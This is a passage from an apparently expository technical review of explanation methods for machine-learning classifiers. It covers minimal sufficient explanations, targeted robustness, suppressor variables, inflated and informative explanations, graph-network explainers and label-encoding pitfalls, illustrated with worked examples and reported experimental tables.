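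They also offer a version that takes less computation because it checks only the cases in a data set, but its explanations aren't guaranteed to hold for new inputs. Suppose the data set contains a mouse and an eagle but no platypus. "It milks its young" may then pass as an explanation of why the mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" as an explanation of why the eagle isn't. A platypus does both, so at least one of these explanations is wrong.

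Constraints learned from data are also dangerous in safety work because they can fail when equipment does. Suppose engineers notice that in normal driving no two of the vehicle's readings differ by more than 0.4, and they add this as a constraint. If the radar reads 1, the lidar and camera can't fall below 0.6, so the score is at least 4 and {radar} is sufficient. But if the lidar and camera both fail and read 0, the score is 1 and the vehicle doesn't brake. The proof is still valid because the constraint excluded this input. "Husbands are married" is true by definition, but a rule drawn from normal operation may not hold during a fault. An overseer should therefore readily accept constraints that are true by definition, and ask which faults would violate each of the others.

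### One wrong label may be worse than another

Under the ordinary definition, a counterexample defeats an explanation no matter what the new label is. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that this can focus the analysis on the wrong mistake. In their example, a network correctly recognises a stop sign. It would most easily mistake the sign for "no passing", which they treat as low risk, but mistaking it for a 60 kph speed limit would be dangerous. An ordinary explanation has to rule out both mistakes, so the "no passing" label largely determines which pixels it contains.

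Suppose a verifier lets certain pixels vary and finds that the score for "stop" stays between 5 and 9, the score for "no passing" between 4 and 6, and the score for "60 kph" between 1 and 3. The ranges for "stop" and "no passing" overlap, so the verifier can't prove that the label never changes. But "stop" always scores higher than "60 kph", which is what the overseer needs to know for some purposes.

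Wang and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Let y be the network's label, t the dangerous alternative and A a set of features. Only the features in A may change, by at most ε, and all the others keep their original values. The network is "targeted ε-robust" for A when

lowest possible score of y > highest possible score of t.

To choose A, their program, ViTaX, first ranks the features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score of t. It then uses a binary search to look for the longest run from the top of this ranking that passes the test. With 16 features, it might test all 16 and fail, then the top eight and fail, then the top four and succeed. It would then try six and fail, then five and succeed, so A would contain the top five. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas the deletion algorithm needs one test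 per feature.

The researchers compared ViTaX with Wu and colleagues' method, which produces ordinary sufficient explanations, on 100 correctly classified images from each of two datasets. "Fidelity" measures how far the worst permitted change to the reported features moves the network towards the dangerous label. For the next column, they replaced the features outside the explanation with features from images of the dangerous class and counted how often the network avoided that label.

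| Data and method | Features reported | Fidelity | Avoided the dangerous label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ViTaX | 121 | 0.56 | 97% | 12 s |
| Digits, Wu and colleagues | 472 | 0.16 | 99% | 700 s |
| Traffic signs, ViTaX | 31 | 0.78 | 70% | 47 s |
| Traffic signs, Wu and colleagues | 765 | 0.10 | 93% | 1,536 s |

The sizes in the table are no evidence that targeting gives shorter sufficient explanations, because the two methods count opposite things. Wu and colleagues count the features that stay fixed while the rest change, whereas ViTaX counts the features that change while the rest stay fixed. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the ViTaX guarantee keeps about 663 of them fixed on average, compared with 472 for the other method.

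A small set from ViTaX is a bad sign about the network. Wang and colleagues say that a robust network yields a large set, because many features can change together without producing the dangerous label, and that an empty set is a sign of fragility. Yet they count a small set as an advantage because, they argue, it isolates the weak point. ViTaX sets can also shrink when ε rises, which a minimum sufficient explanation can never do. When they raised ε from about 0.10 to 0.22 on one network for digits, the average set shrank from 476 features to 238.

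The idea of targeting can be separated from this way of counting. One could call S sufficient against t when

f(z) ≠ t for every z in R with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

This condition is weaker than keeping the label the same, so the smallest set that meets it is never larger than the minimum explanation and may be much smaller. The features outside ViTaX's set A meet this condition for changes of up to ε. But ViTaX doesn't search for the smallest such set. It frees the most sensitive features first, while a search for a short explanation would normally free the least sensitive ones first.

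A targeted proof also rules out only one wrong label. Wang and colleagues say their guarantee shows that the original label "persists", but the inequality excludes only t. For a 50 speed-limit sign, their solver certified a set of features against the end-of-80-limit sign but reported that the same set was not robust against the 60 speed-limit sign. Even the stop-sign example is less clear than it looks, because a car that reads a stop sign as "no passing" doesn't stop either. An overseer would need to list every label that leads to a dangerous action and obtain a proof against each. Targeted proofs therefore suit accident investigations, where the confusion is already known, better than audits, where nobody may have thought to list the dangerous label.

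### The model and the world

The traffic-sign network in these tests had an accuracy of about 85 per cent. Wang and colleagues explained only predictions they knew to be correct, which nobody supervising a running system can do. Wrong predictions also have sufficient explanations, and the proofs are equally valid. If the network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit, a verifier can still prove which pixels guarantee that classification.

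An explanation can also mislead people about the world when the prediction is right. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes suppressor variables, which are features that carry no information about the outcome but help a model interpret another feature. In its medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model must allow for the patient's age to tell whether a reading is high.

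Some invented numbers make it possible to work out the formal explanation. Suppose that a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, that the disease adds 20, and that it is equally common at every age from 20 to 80. A linear model with two features then detects the disease perfectly by flagging a patient when

pressure − age/2 > 110,

since the left-hand side is 100 for every healthy person and 120 for every ill one.

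A patient aged 40 with a pressure of 140 has a score of 120, and the model flags the disease. If only the pressure is fixed, the age can rise to 80, which lowers the score to 100 and removes the flag. If only the age is fixed, the pressure can fall to 120, with the same result. Neither feature is sufficient alone, so the only minimal explanation is {pressure, age}. Age is therefore necessary to this prediction, even though knowing someone's age gives no information about whether they have the disease.

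The two counterexamples are a healthy 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 and a healthy 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120. Both people could exist, so constraints on the inputs don't rule them out.

The example is a version of the simplest case that Haufe and colleagues analyse. The first feature is the outcome minus a disturbance, x₁ = y − x₂, and the second feature is the disturbance itself, which is unrelated to y. The best linear model adds the two features and recovers y exactly. Its output is statistically independent of x₂, even though x₂ has as much weight as x₁. In a noisier case, the best weight on the suppressor x₂, divided by the weight on the informative feature x₁, is −c × s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of noise in the two features and c is the correlation between the two noises. This ratio has no upper limit in size, so even a very heavy weight doesn't show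 that a feature is informative.

Most popular heuristic methods share the problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a range of these methods on a two-feature problem and found that most give importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues include LIME and SHAP in their list of affected methods. They don't list sufficient explanations, but the blood-pressure calculation shows that even a provably sufficient explanation can give importance to a suppressor.

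The explanation is true of the model, which would not have flagged an 80-year-old with the same blood pressure. A defender of formal explanation can fairly say that the mistake lies in reading it as a statement about the disease. Haufe and colleagues would accept much of this, since they complain that most methods lack a clearly defined question to answer, and formal explanations have one. But that question involves only the network, the input and the perturbation region. It leaves out the true outcome and how the features are related in the population, and Haufe and colleagues argue that checking a model's quality often requires both.

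An auditor who overlooks this could do harm. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev want auditors to be able to check whether a protected feature such as gender appears in any explanation of a decision. In the blood-pressure model, the same check would find age in an explanation for every patient the model flags. Suppose the auditor concludes that the model discriminates by age and has age removed, and the clinic then flags everyone with a pressure above 135. The new model wrongly flags healthy people over 70 and misses ill people under 30, whereas the old one made no mistakes at any age.

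Doctors could make a similar error with the counterexamples. A drug that lowers the 40-year-old's pressure to 125 brings the score down to 105 and removes the flag, but that doesn't mean the drug has cured the disease. Haufe and colleagues also warn against treating a symptom because a model's output depends on it.

Their remedy is to use the data as well. A technique called Pattern, for example, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the blood-pressure case, it gives age no importance because ill and healthy people have the same spread of ages. An auditor who finds a protected feature in a minimal explanation can similarly check whether the feature is associated with the true outcome, and whether the model's errors affect one group more, before deciding that the model should not have the feature.

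## Why would a smaller explanation say more?

Advocates of formal explanation look for small sets of input features because the whole input is always sufficient, but an overseer learns nothing from it beyond the prediction. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) write that sufficient explanations "should be as small as possible" to be useful in practice. *FAME* takes the strongest position: "A smaller explanation is strictly better, provided it remains sufficient." The argument is that size is the only measure left for comparing two formal explanations, because the verifier already guarantees that both are faithful to the network.

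This works only if an explanation's size reflects something an overseer wants. Ease of use aside, a smaller explanation might imply more, apply to more inputs, or reveal more of the network's overall rule. In the braking example, the answer differs for each of these.

### What the claim implies

Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so "the lidar is sufficient" implies "the lidar and camera are sufficient", but not the reverse. Removing an unneeded feature therefore always gives a stronger claim.

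This reasoning can rank two sets only when one contains the other, so it can't rank {lidar} against {camera, radar}. For a vehicle that brakes only when the lidar reads 1, {lidar} is sufficient and {camera, radar} isn't. For a vehicle that brakes only when the camera and radar both read 1, {camera, radar} is sufficient and {lidar} isn't. Neither set's sufficiency implies the other's, even though {lidar} is half the size.

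The experiments in *FAME* raise the same problem. On a network for handwritten digits, FAME's fast first stage produced explanations averaging 122 pixels, including some unnecessary ones. VeriX+, a successor to Wu and colleagues' method, produced minimal explanations averaging 160 pixels. A minimal explanation can't contain a smaller sufficient one, so whenever VeriX+'s explanation for an image was larger than FAME's, it did not contain FAME's. In those cases, logical strength is not a reason to prefer the smaller explanation.

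Ranking by size also puts the empty set first whenever it is sufficient. Saying that the empty set is sufficient is the strongest possible claim, since it implies that every other set is sufficient too, but it gives an auditor no features to examine.

### How many inputs it covers

Suppose each of the three sensors can read only 0 or 1, so there are eight inputs. The explanation {lidar} applies to the four inputs in which the lidar reads 1, and {camera, radar} applies to the two in which both the camera and radar read 1. Each extra on-off feature halves the coverage, so an explanation with k of n such features covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs. We can rank any two sets by coverage, and here the minimum explanation always covers the most.

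A smaller explanation can cover fewer inputs when some features have more possible values than others. Fixing one feature that has 100 equally common values covers 1 per cent of inputs, while fixing two independent yes-or-no features covers 25 per cent if both answers are equally common.

Two explanations of the same size can also differ in coverage, as {not pregnant} and {male} did in the X-ray example. Each contains one feature, so Cooper and Amgoud could choose between them only by comparing coverage.

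An overseer probably cares how often an explanation applies to the inputs the system actually receives. On a day when heavy rain often blinds the lidar, {camera, radar} may apply to more braking decisions than {lidar} does. Counting features is a poor substitute for measuring this directly.

### Widening exact values

If the sensors can again take any value from 0 to 1, the explanation {lidar} guarantees braking only when the lidar reads exactly 1, not 0.99. Continuous readings almost never repeat exactly, so the guarantee almost never applies to another reading. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, say that such explanations describe "zero-volume spaces".

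Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each exact value with a set of values. An inflated explanation starts from a minimal explanation S and gives each feature i in S a set Eᵢ, which contains the original value xᵢ, such that

f(z) = f(x) for every input z with zᵢ in Eᵢ for all i in S.

Each Eᵢ must also be as large as possible, meaning that adding any other value would break the guarantee. For a measurement, Eᵢ is usually an interval, and for a category such as colour, it is a list.

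One of their examples is a program that grades students. It computes a score from marks out of 10:

score = the larger of (0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework) and the project mark.

A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project, which gives a score of 8. The quiz mark of 5 and the project mark of 8 together are one minimal explanation of the B. The project mark keeps the score at 8 or above, and with a quiz mark of 5 the weighted sum can't exceed 8.5.

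To inflate this explanation, the program raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2. At 6.6 the weighted sum can reach at most 8.98, but at 6.8 it can reach 9.04, which would earn an A. The quiz mark can also fall to 0, because the project mark alone secures the B. The project mark can then range from 7 to 8.8, so any student with a project mark in that range and a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 gets a B. If marks were spread evenly from 0 to 10, this rule would cover about 12 per cent of students, while the original explanation would cover none.

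The number of features is still two, so counting features doesn't show the improvement. Izza and colleagues tried the method on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and it widened the explanations on 35 of 38 data sets.

The result depends on the order in which the program widens the features. In the braking example, {camera, radar} guarantees braking as long as 2 × camera + radar > 2.5. If the program widens the camera first, the camera can take any value above 0.75, but the radar then has to stay at exactly 1, so the explanation still covers zero volume of the input space.

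*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses this with a method called Twostep. It first widens each feature's range only part of the way, to leave room for the others, and then widens each in turn as far as it can. If the first pass goes halfway, the result for the vehicle is a camera reading above 0.81 and a radar reading of at least 0.88, which covers 2.3 per cent of inputs if readings are evenly spread. The smaller explanation, {lidar}, still covers more, because it inflates to any lidar reading above 0.83, or 17 per cent of inputs.

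Rocha Filho and colleagues compared Twostep with Onestep, which widens each feature fully before moving to the next. They explained small neural networks with one hidden layer and measured the average number of records in the data set that each explanation covered. For the Twostep figures below, the first pass widened each feature a quarter of the way.

| Data set | Features | Records | Covered, Onestep | Covered, Twostep |
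|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 4 | 748 | 149.6 | 157.8 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 768 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On all five data sets with 13 or more features, an explanation covered almost nothing but the record it was explaining. A likely reason is that a record must meet every condition in the explanation to be covered. If an explanation has ten features and half the records fall within each feature's interval independently, only about one record in 1,000 meets all ten conditions. This is probably the best practical argument for small explanations, because removing a feature leaves one fewer condition for other records to meet.

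Yet the explanation with the widest coverage can include every feature. The inequality 3 × lidar + 2 × camera + 1 × radar > 2.5 uses all three sensors and covers every input for which the vehicle brakes, which is 66 per cent of evenly spread inputs. No set of separate intervals for the sensors can match this coverage, because the lowest reading of one sensor that still triggers braking depends on the other two.

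Labbaf and colleagues look for explanations of this kind. They take a solver's proof that the prediction can't change and extract a formula about the input features that still guarantees the label. On a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, ordinary minimal explanations fixed 8.1 features on average. The new formulas fixed none, but contained 51 inequalities. Exhaustive simplification reduced that number to between 3.8 and 6.4, depending on the variant, but ran out of time on larger networks. These counts aren't comparable with the 8.1 fixed values, because a single inequality can involve many features.

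The formulas also covered larger areas than intervals did when the researchers plotted pairs of features. But across all 13 features, neither region contained the other.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to deeper networks in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They describe a trade-off between generality and interpretability, and concede that their explanations "remain large and complex", so people need separate tools to visualise them. A researcher who values coverage most may therefore reject FAME's claim that smaller is strictly better.

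### Recovering the whole rule

An auditor usually wants to know how a system behaves in general. With on-off sensors, we can count exactly how much the auditor learns from each explanation. Three sensors give eight possible inputs, and the auditor has seen the vehicle brake when all three read 1. The other seven decisions are unknown, so 2⁷ = 128 rules are possible. Each proof about that braking decision eliminates some of them.

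| What the auditor knows | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| The vehicle braked | 128 |
| {camera, radar} is sufficient | 64 |
| {camera, radar} is sufficient and minimal | 36 |
| {lidar} is sufficient | 16 |
| {lidar} is sufficient and minimal | 15 |
| {lidar} and {camera, radar} are both sufficient | 8 |
| They are the only two minimal explanations | 2 |

The smaller explanation is more informative here, but {lidar} alone still leaves 16 possible rules, including one under which the vehicle ignores its camera and radar. Adding the larger explanation leaves eight, so an auditor who discards it because it isn't the minimum loses information.

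A proof of minimality also helps because it shows that if any feature in the set were free, the vehicle would fail to brake for some input. For {camera, radar}, the proof eliminates 28 rules.

The complete list of minimal explanations for the original input leaves two possible rules. One is "lidar, or camera and radar". The other is the same except that the vehicle also brakes when all three sensors read 0, perhaps as a precaution against total sensor failure. To choose between them, the auditor has to know something more, such as that a higher reading never stops the vehicle from braking. This is true of the vehicle in the example because all its weights are positive, so it follows the first rule.

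For larger models, the complete list may be too long to write down. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear classifier with 1,000 on-off features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the classifier answers "yes" when the total reaches 1,250. If every feature is on, each minimal explanation consists of the first feature and any 250 of the others. The number of such sets has more than 200 digits, but one sentence describes the rule. An auditor would learn far more from that sentence than from any single 251-feature explanation.

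### When an explanation rules nothing out

Counting the remaining rules is a small version of the test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, last revised in November 2026. The test starts with a class F of functions that the model might be, given what the overseer already knows. The prediction narrows F to F_predict, the functions that give the same output for this input. The explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the functions for which the explanation is also valid.

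An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict. To be informative, it has to pass a stricter test. Draw a random sample of n inputs and consider every way in which the functions in each set could label them. The explanation is informative for that n if

Pr[ F_explain allows fewer labellings of the sample than F_predict ] > 0.

In the braking example, suppose the sample includes an input where only the lidar reads 1. An overseer who knows only that the vehicle braked when all three sensors read 1 can't tell what it will do on this input. The explanation {lidar} implies that it will brake, so {lidar} is informative.

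An explanation can be non-trivial without being informative. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its regions, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Reporting a slope of zero at some input therefore rules out only trees with a boundary exactly at that input. For any finite sample, each of those trees has a counterpart that labels the sample the same way but has no boundary at that input, so the overseer learns nothing about other cases.

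The earlier result on anchors relies on this test. For decision trees of unlimited depth, only perfect anchors are informative. The theorem assumes numerical inputs drawn from a distribution with a positive density everywhere. Imperfect anchors become informative for trees with at most K levels of questions, because K levels allow at most 2ᴷ regions. Once a sample is large enough to use all these regions, there is no room left to adjust the tree's precision.

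The negative result therefore doesn't apply to rules with precision 1, which include explanations proved sufficient over the whole input space. A perfect anchor identifies a region of positive probability where the label is known, and some of the sampled inputs may fall there.

But an explanation that fixes a continuous measurement at an exact value has no such region. We can change any deep tree that gives the original prediction so that it gives that label throughout a slab around the fixed value. If the slab is thin enough to contain no sampled input, the explanation is valid for the new tree, and every label in the sample stays the same. By this definition, the explanation is therefore uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even though it has been proved valid. Inflating it to intervals of positive width makes it informative as well as easier to read.

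Knowing how quickly the network's score can change would also help. Fixing the lidar at 1 guarantees a score of at least 3, which is 0.5 above the braking threshold. The score changes by 3 for each unit of lidar, so the reading can fall by just under 0.17 before the guarantee fails. This gives the same interval as inflation did.

The negative result also holds for any finite number of imperfect anchors, provided they don't overlap. If the model could be an arbitrarily deep tree, an auditor who gathers thousands of non-overlapping anchors with 99 per cent precision still can't exclude any pattern of labels on new cases with certainty. High-probability conclusions may still be possible, but the paper leaves these to future research.

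The test is a limited guide to size. It gives only a yes or no, so a perfect anchor passes whether it covers half of all inputs or one in a billion. The paper calls informativeness a necessary but "by no means sufficient" condition for a useful explanation. Its framework is for tabular data, and the anchor theorem concerns decision trees rather than neural networks.

The definition also doesn't account for the effort of working out what known facts imply. An auditor who has the network's weights already knows which function it is, so F contains a single function and no explanation can narrow it further. But they can't see from a million weights that the lidar alone guarantees braking, so they would still learn something from a proof that it does.

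## How can a small explanation mislead?

The explanation {lidar} is true, but an overseer who sees no other explanation of the braking decision may wrongly conclude that the vehicle would not have braked without the lidar.

A small explanation can mislead because it leaves out something that a longer one would contain, or because it only had to pass a weak test. Asking for more features helps with omissions but does not fix a weak test, so it is important to know which problem an explanation has.

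### One reason hides another

The overseer in this example has mistaken a sufficient feature for a necessary one, which would appear in every minimal explanation. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation. All three sensors are relevant to the braking decision, but none is necessary.

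One verifier query can determine whether a feature is necessary. The query fixes every other feature and lets this one vary. If the label can change, every sufficient explanation must include the feature, so it is necessary. If the label can't change, the other features are sufficient without it, and the deletion algorithm can reduce them to a minimal explanation. When only the lidar varies, the score never falls below 3, so the lidar is not necessary.

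Finding out what a short explanation leaves out is harder, because a prediction can have too many minimal explanations to go through. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. This is true even for classifiers like the vehicle's, in which a higher reading never stops the braking, although checking whether a feature is necessary is fast for these classifiers.

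Engineers give a vehicle several sensors so that it can keep working if one fails. Minimal explanations tend to hide this protection because they can leave out the backups. The vehicle in the example still brakes if any one sensor drops to 0 while the other two read 1, but an investigator who sees only {lidar} could report that braking depended on a single sensor. The longer explanation {camera, radar} also leaves out a sensor, the lidar, so the main problem is showing only one explanation when there are several.

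A partial remedy is to list several explanations that share no features, as Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) do in *What made you do this?* Their program masks features one at a time, replacing each with a neutral value such as the average, and always chooses the one whose loss lowers the score least. Once all are masked, it restores features in reverse order until the score passes the threshold, and the restored features form one explanation. The program then masks that explanation and repeats the process on the remaining features, stopping when they can no longer bring the score to the threshold. In one beer review that a network had rated positive for aroma, the program found three separate groups of words that were each enough for the rating.

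If 0 is the neutral value, the program finds {lidar} for the braking decision and then {camera, radar}, so the overseer sees both reasons. But the program can still miss reasons that share a feature. Huang and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 1 when at least two of its first three features are 1. If all three are 1, any two of them form a minimal explanation. The program would list one pair and stop, because the remaining feature isn't enough by itself. The overseer wouldn't learn that this feature matters as much as the other two.

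Another remedy is to look for one set of features that is both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as necessary if giving its features random values returns the model's average output to roughly its baseline. Suppose one set of τ₁ features is sufficient, another of τ₂ features is necessary, and adding features to either set preserves its property. The paper proves that, if the tolerances are tight enough, some set with fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ features is both sufficient and necessary.

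The worst-case counterpart of a necessary set is a contrastive explanation, which Ignatiev and colleagues use to answer "why not?". The vehicle's two contrastive explanations, {lidar, camera} and {lidar, radar}, are also both sufficient. An overseer who sees {lidar, camera} knows that these two readings guaranteed braking and that losing both could have prevented it. The lidar is sufficient alone, so the camera is included only to answer "why not?", but including it would have prevented the overseer's mistake.

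### A test that is too weak

Graph neural networks take a graph as input, a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In some of these networks, one module selects part of the graph as the explanation, and another predicts the label from that part alone. Training rewards correct labels and small explanations.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, worked out what several popular versions of this training aim for. They assume that the second module always gives the true label and that the first makes clear yes-or-no choices. The training objective then reaches its optimum exactly when the chosen part is what they call a trivial explanation. Write g for the classifier and G for the graph. A part R of the graph is a trivial explanation when

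g(R) = g(G), and no smaller part of G gets the same label.

A sufficient explanation has to meet a stronger condition:

g(R′) = g(G) for every R′ that contains R and lies within G.

A trivial explanation R only has to pass a test with the rest of the graph deleted, while a sufficient explanation must also pass when any portion of the rest is left in place.

Azzolin and colleagues prove by example that two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations. One classifier outputs "yes" if the graph contains at least one edge, and the other outputs "yes" if every node has at least one edge. For a graph with two joined nodes and a third node on its own, the first outputs "yes" and the second outputs "no".

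An auditor could collect every trivial explanation of every graph on which the two classifiers agree and still not know which classifier produced them. If both label a graph "yes", it must contain an edge. Both also label a single edge with its two end nodes "yes", and neither labels anything smaller "yes", so the graph's single edges are the only trivial explanations under either classifier. If both label a graph "no", any single node is a trivial explanation under both, because both label a single node "no".

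Sufficient explanations can distinguish the two classifiers. If the graph is a triangle, one edge is sufficient for the classifier that looks for any edge. It isn't sufficient for the classifier that checks every node, because removing the other two edges would leave the third node with none. A sufficient explanation for that classifier needs two of the triangle's edges.

Trivial explanations can also identify the wrong part of a graph. The classifier that checks every node outputs "no" for the graph with two joined nodes and one isolated node. Each of the three nodes is a trivial explanation, because any node is isolated once the program deletes everything else, but a user would expect the explanation to be the isolated node.

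The weak definition causes these failures. It is harmless when the label depends on whether the graph contains some pattern, such as a ring of atoms, because adding more of the graph can't remove the pattern. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for positive predictions of this kind, every trivial explanation is a minimal sufficient one.

Even a provably sufficient explanation can score zero for faithfulness. The measure they use combines a sufficiency score with a necessity score, and it is zero if either score is zero. Suppose a classifier labels graphs by whether they have at least one edge. In a graph with several edges, any single edge is a perfectly sufficient explanation. But its necessity score is zero, because the label stays the same when that edge is removed and the others remain. This is the same as the lidar problem.

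Stronger explanations can be too large to be useful. For the classifier that looks for any edge, the explanation with the best faithfulness score is the whole graph. For the classifier that checks every node, a sufficient explanation of a "yes" must include an edge at every node, which means at least 500 edges for a graph with 1,000 nodes. Azzolin and colleagues therefore add a second channel to the network, a simple linear rule, for patterns that are hard to express as part of the graph. On a task that asked whether red or blue nodes were more common, their networks relied on this rule alone and kept an accuracy of 99 to 100 per cent with the graph channel switched off. The explanation "there are more red nodes than blue" is short and complete, while a list of nodes and edges would be long and still leave something out.

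### Answers hidden in the choice of features

The theorem about trivial explanations assumes that the module making the prediction always gives the true label. In practice, that module is usually trained together with the one that picks the features, and this can produce a code in which the choice of features signals the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found such a code in image explainers. In these explainers, a selector network receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor network gives the label from those features alone.

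L2X, an explainer of this type, reached an accuracy of 96.0 per cent on images of handwritten digits while selecting only one pixel from each. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position. For instance, it could choose one position for every 3 and another for every 7, and the predictor would only have to learn which position went with which digit.

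Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective encourages this. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalises each extra feature, then the best possible selector picks at most one feature. The demand for a small explanation therefore contributes to the problem, because it rewards a code that uses almost none of the image.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen pixels, so that the pixels' positions carried no information about the digit. EVAL-X was 11.4 per cent accurate on the pixels L2X chose, barely better than guessing. Their own explainer, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections. On the pixels REAL-X chose, its own predictor was 93.8 per cent accurate and EVAL-X was 86.7 per cent accurate.

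They repeated the test on chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent. Two radiologists then ranked the explanations from four methods on 50 X-rays, judging whether each gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X came last at 3.57.

A code can also omit the feature that determines which other features matter. In one example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die, and a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. Including the heart scan in the explanation reveals the blood test result to the predictor, so the selector leaves the blood test out. An auditor would then miss a feature that affects every patient's prediction. In three artificial data sets with this structure, L2X included the determining feature in only 24 to 62 per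 cent of cases, while REAL-X always included it.

A verifier would reject L2X's single-pixel explanations if it checked the selector and predictor together. Changing the other 783 pixels can turn a 3 into a 7. The selector then picks a different position, and the label changes. If the proof covers only the predictor, the explanation passes automatically, because that pixel is the predictor's only input. An auditor of a self-explaining model therefore needs a proof that covers the whole system.

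Tests of explanations are easier to game when they don't require proof. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to build explanations that encode the label and still pass the EVAL-X test. One picks words that are statistically associated with the predicted label. The other queries the EVAL-X predictor until it finds a single word that produces the desired label. Neither method uses any information about how the original model works except its predictions.

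### Features that mean nothing to a person

A small explanation can be faithful to a model and still make no sense to the person reading it. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the network's confidence, as long as the prediction stays the same. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", one network gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the procedure had cut the question down to the single word "did", the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

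The researchers then asked crowd workers to do the same tasks with full and reduced texts, on 200 examples per task that the networks had answered correctly. They also retrained the networks to be uncertain about reduced texts. The table gives the workers' scores and the average number of words left in the reduced texts. The scores in the last row are for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other.

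| Task | Score, full text | Words left | Score, reduced text | Words left after retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 2.3 | 31.7 | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| Questions about an image | 76.1 | 2.3 | 40.6 | 2.9 | 51.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 76.4 | 1.5 | 27.7 | 2.2 | 32.4 |

Before the retraining, workers hardly preferred the reduced texts to texts of the same length with words deleted at random. The retraining made the reduced texts longer and more meaningful, and barely changed the networks' accuracy on full texts. For example, the question about Tesla then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?".

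Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They ranked the pixels in 1,024-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, using the masking procedure that had found the groups of words in beer reviews. They then kept the top 5 per cent, about 51 pixels, and blanked out the rest. One network classified 95.2 per cent of the full photographs correctly and 94.8 per cent of the reduced ones. With 51 random pixels, its accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. Four people classified 100 of the reduced photographs with an average accuracy of 19.2 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent for people who see full photographs.

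On larger photographs, the selected pixels often lay outside the object. A network recognised a pizza mainly from the plate and the table, and it recognised traffic lights from pixels in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, where a classifier finds strong evidence in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people.

Both groups argue that the models are at fault. When a team's name ranks as the least important word in a question about that team, Feng and colleagues say the network gives the name too little weight. Carter and colleagues add that a faithful method should output nonsense if the network relies on nonsense, and that a method designed to produce sensible explanations could make a bad network look good. The argument works well for an auditor, who would rather learn about the sky pixels before the vehicle is on the road. It helps less with a single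 decision, because the person on duty can't tell whether those pixels are a good reason to trust the label.

The reply also depends on the explanations being faithful, and both experiments used a weak test of this. They checked that the prediction stayed the same when the other features were removed, but not when those features took other values. If the network ever gives a different answer to another question about the Tesla paragraph that contains "did", then that word isn't a sufficient explanation over all questions about the paragraph. The pixel sets came from SIS, a masking procedure that produced no verifiably sufficient explanations in Bassan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. A proven explanation of the same predictions would probably contain many more words or pixels, unless the analyst chose a very small ε.

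Carter and colleagues also argue that the 51 pixels contain real evidence about the object. They trained new networks only on the reduced photographs, and one classified 95.0 per cent of new reduced photographs correctly. But the procedure had picked pixels that supported the original network's label, so their positions may have encoded that label, as L2X's did. Jethani and colleagues raised this objection to retraining tests in general, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) repeats it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the pixels' colours and how much from their positions.

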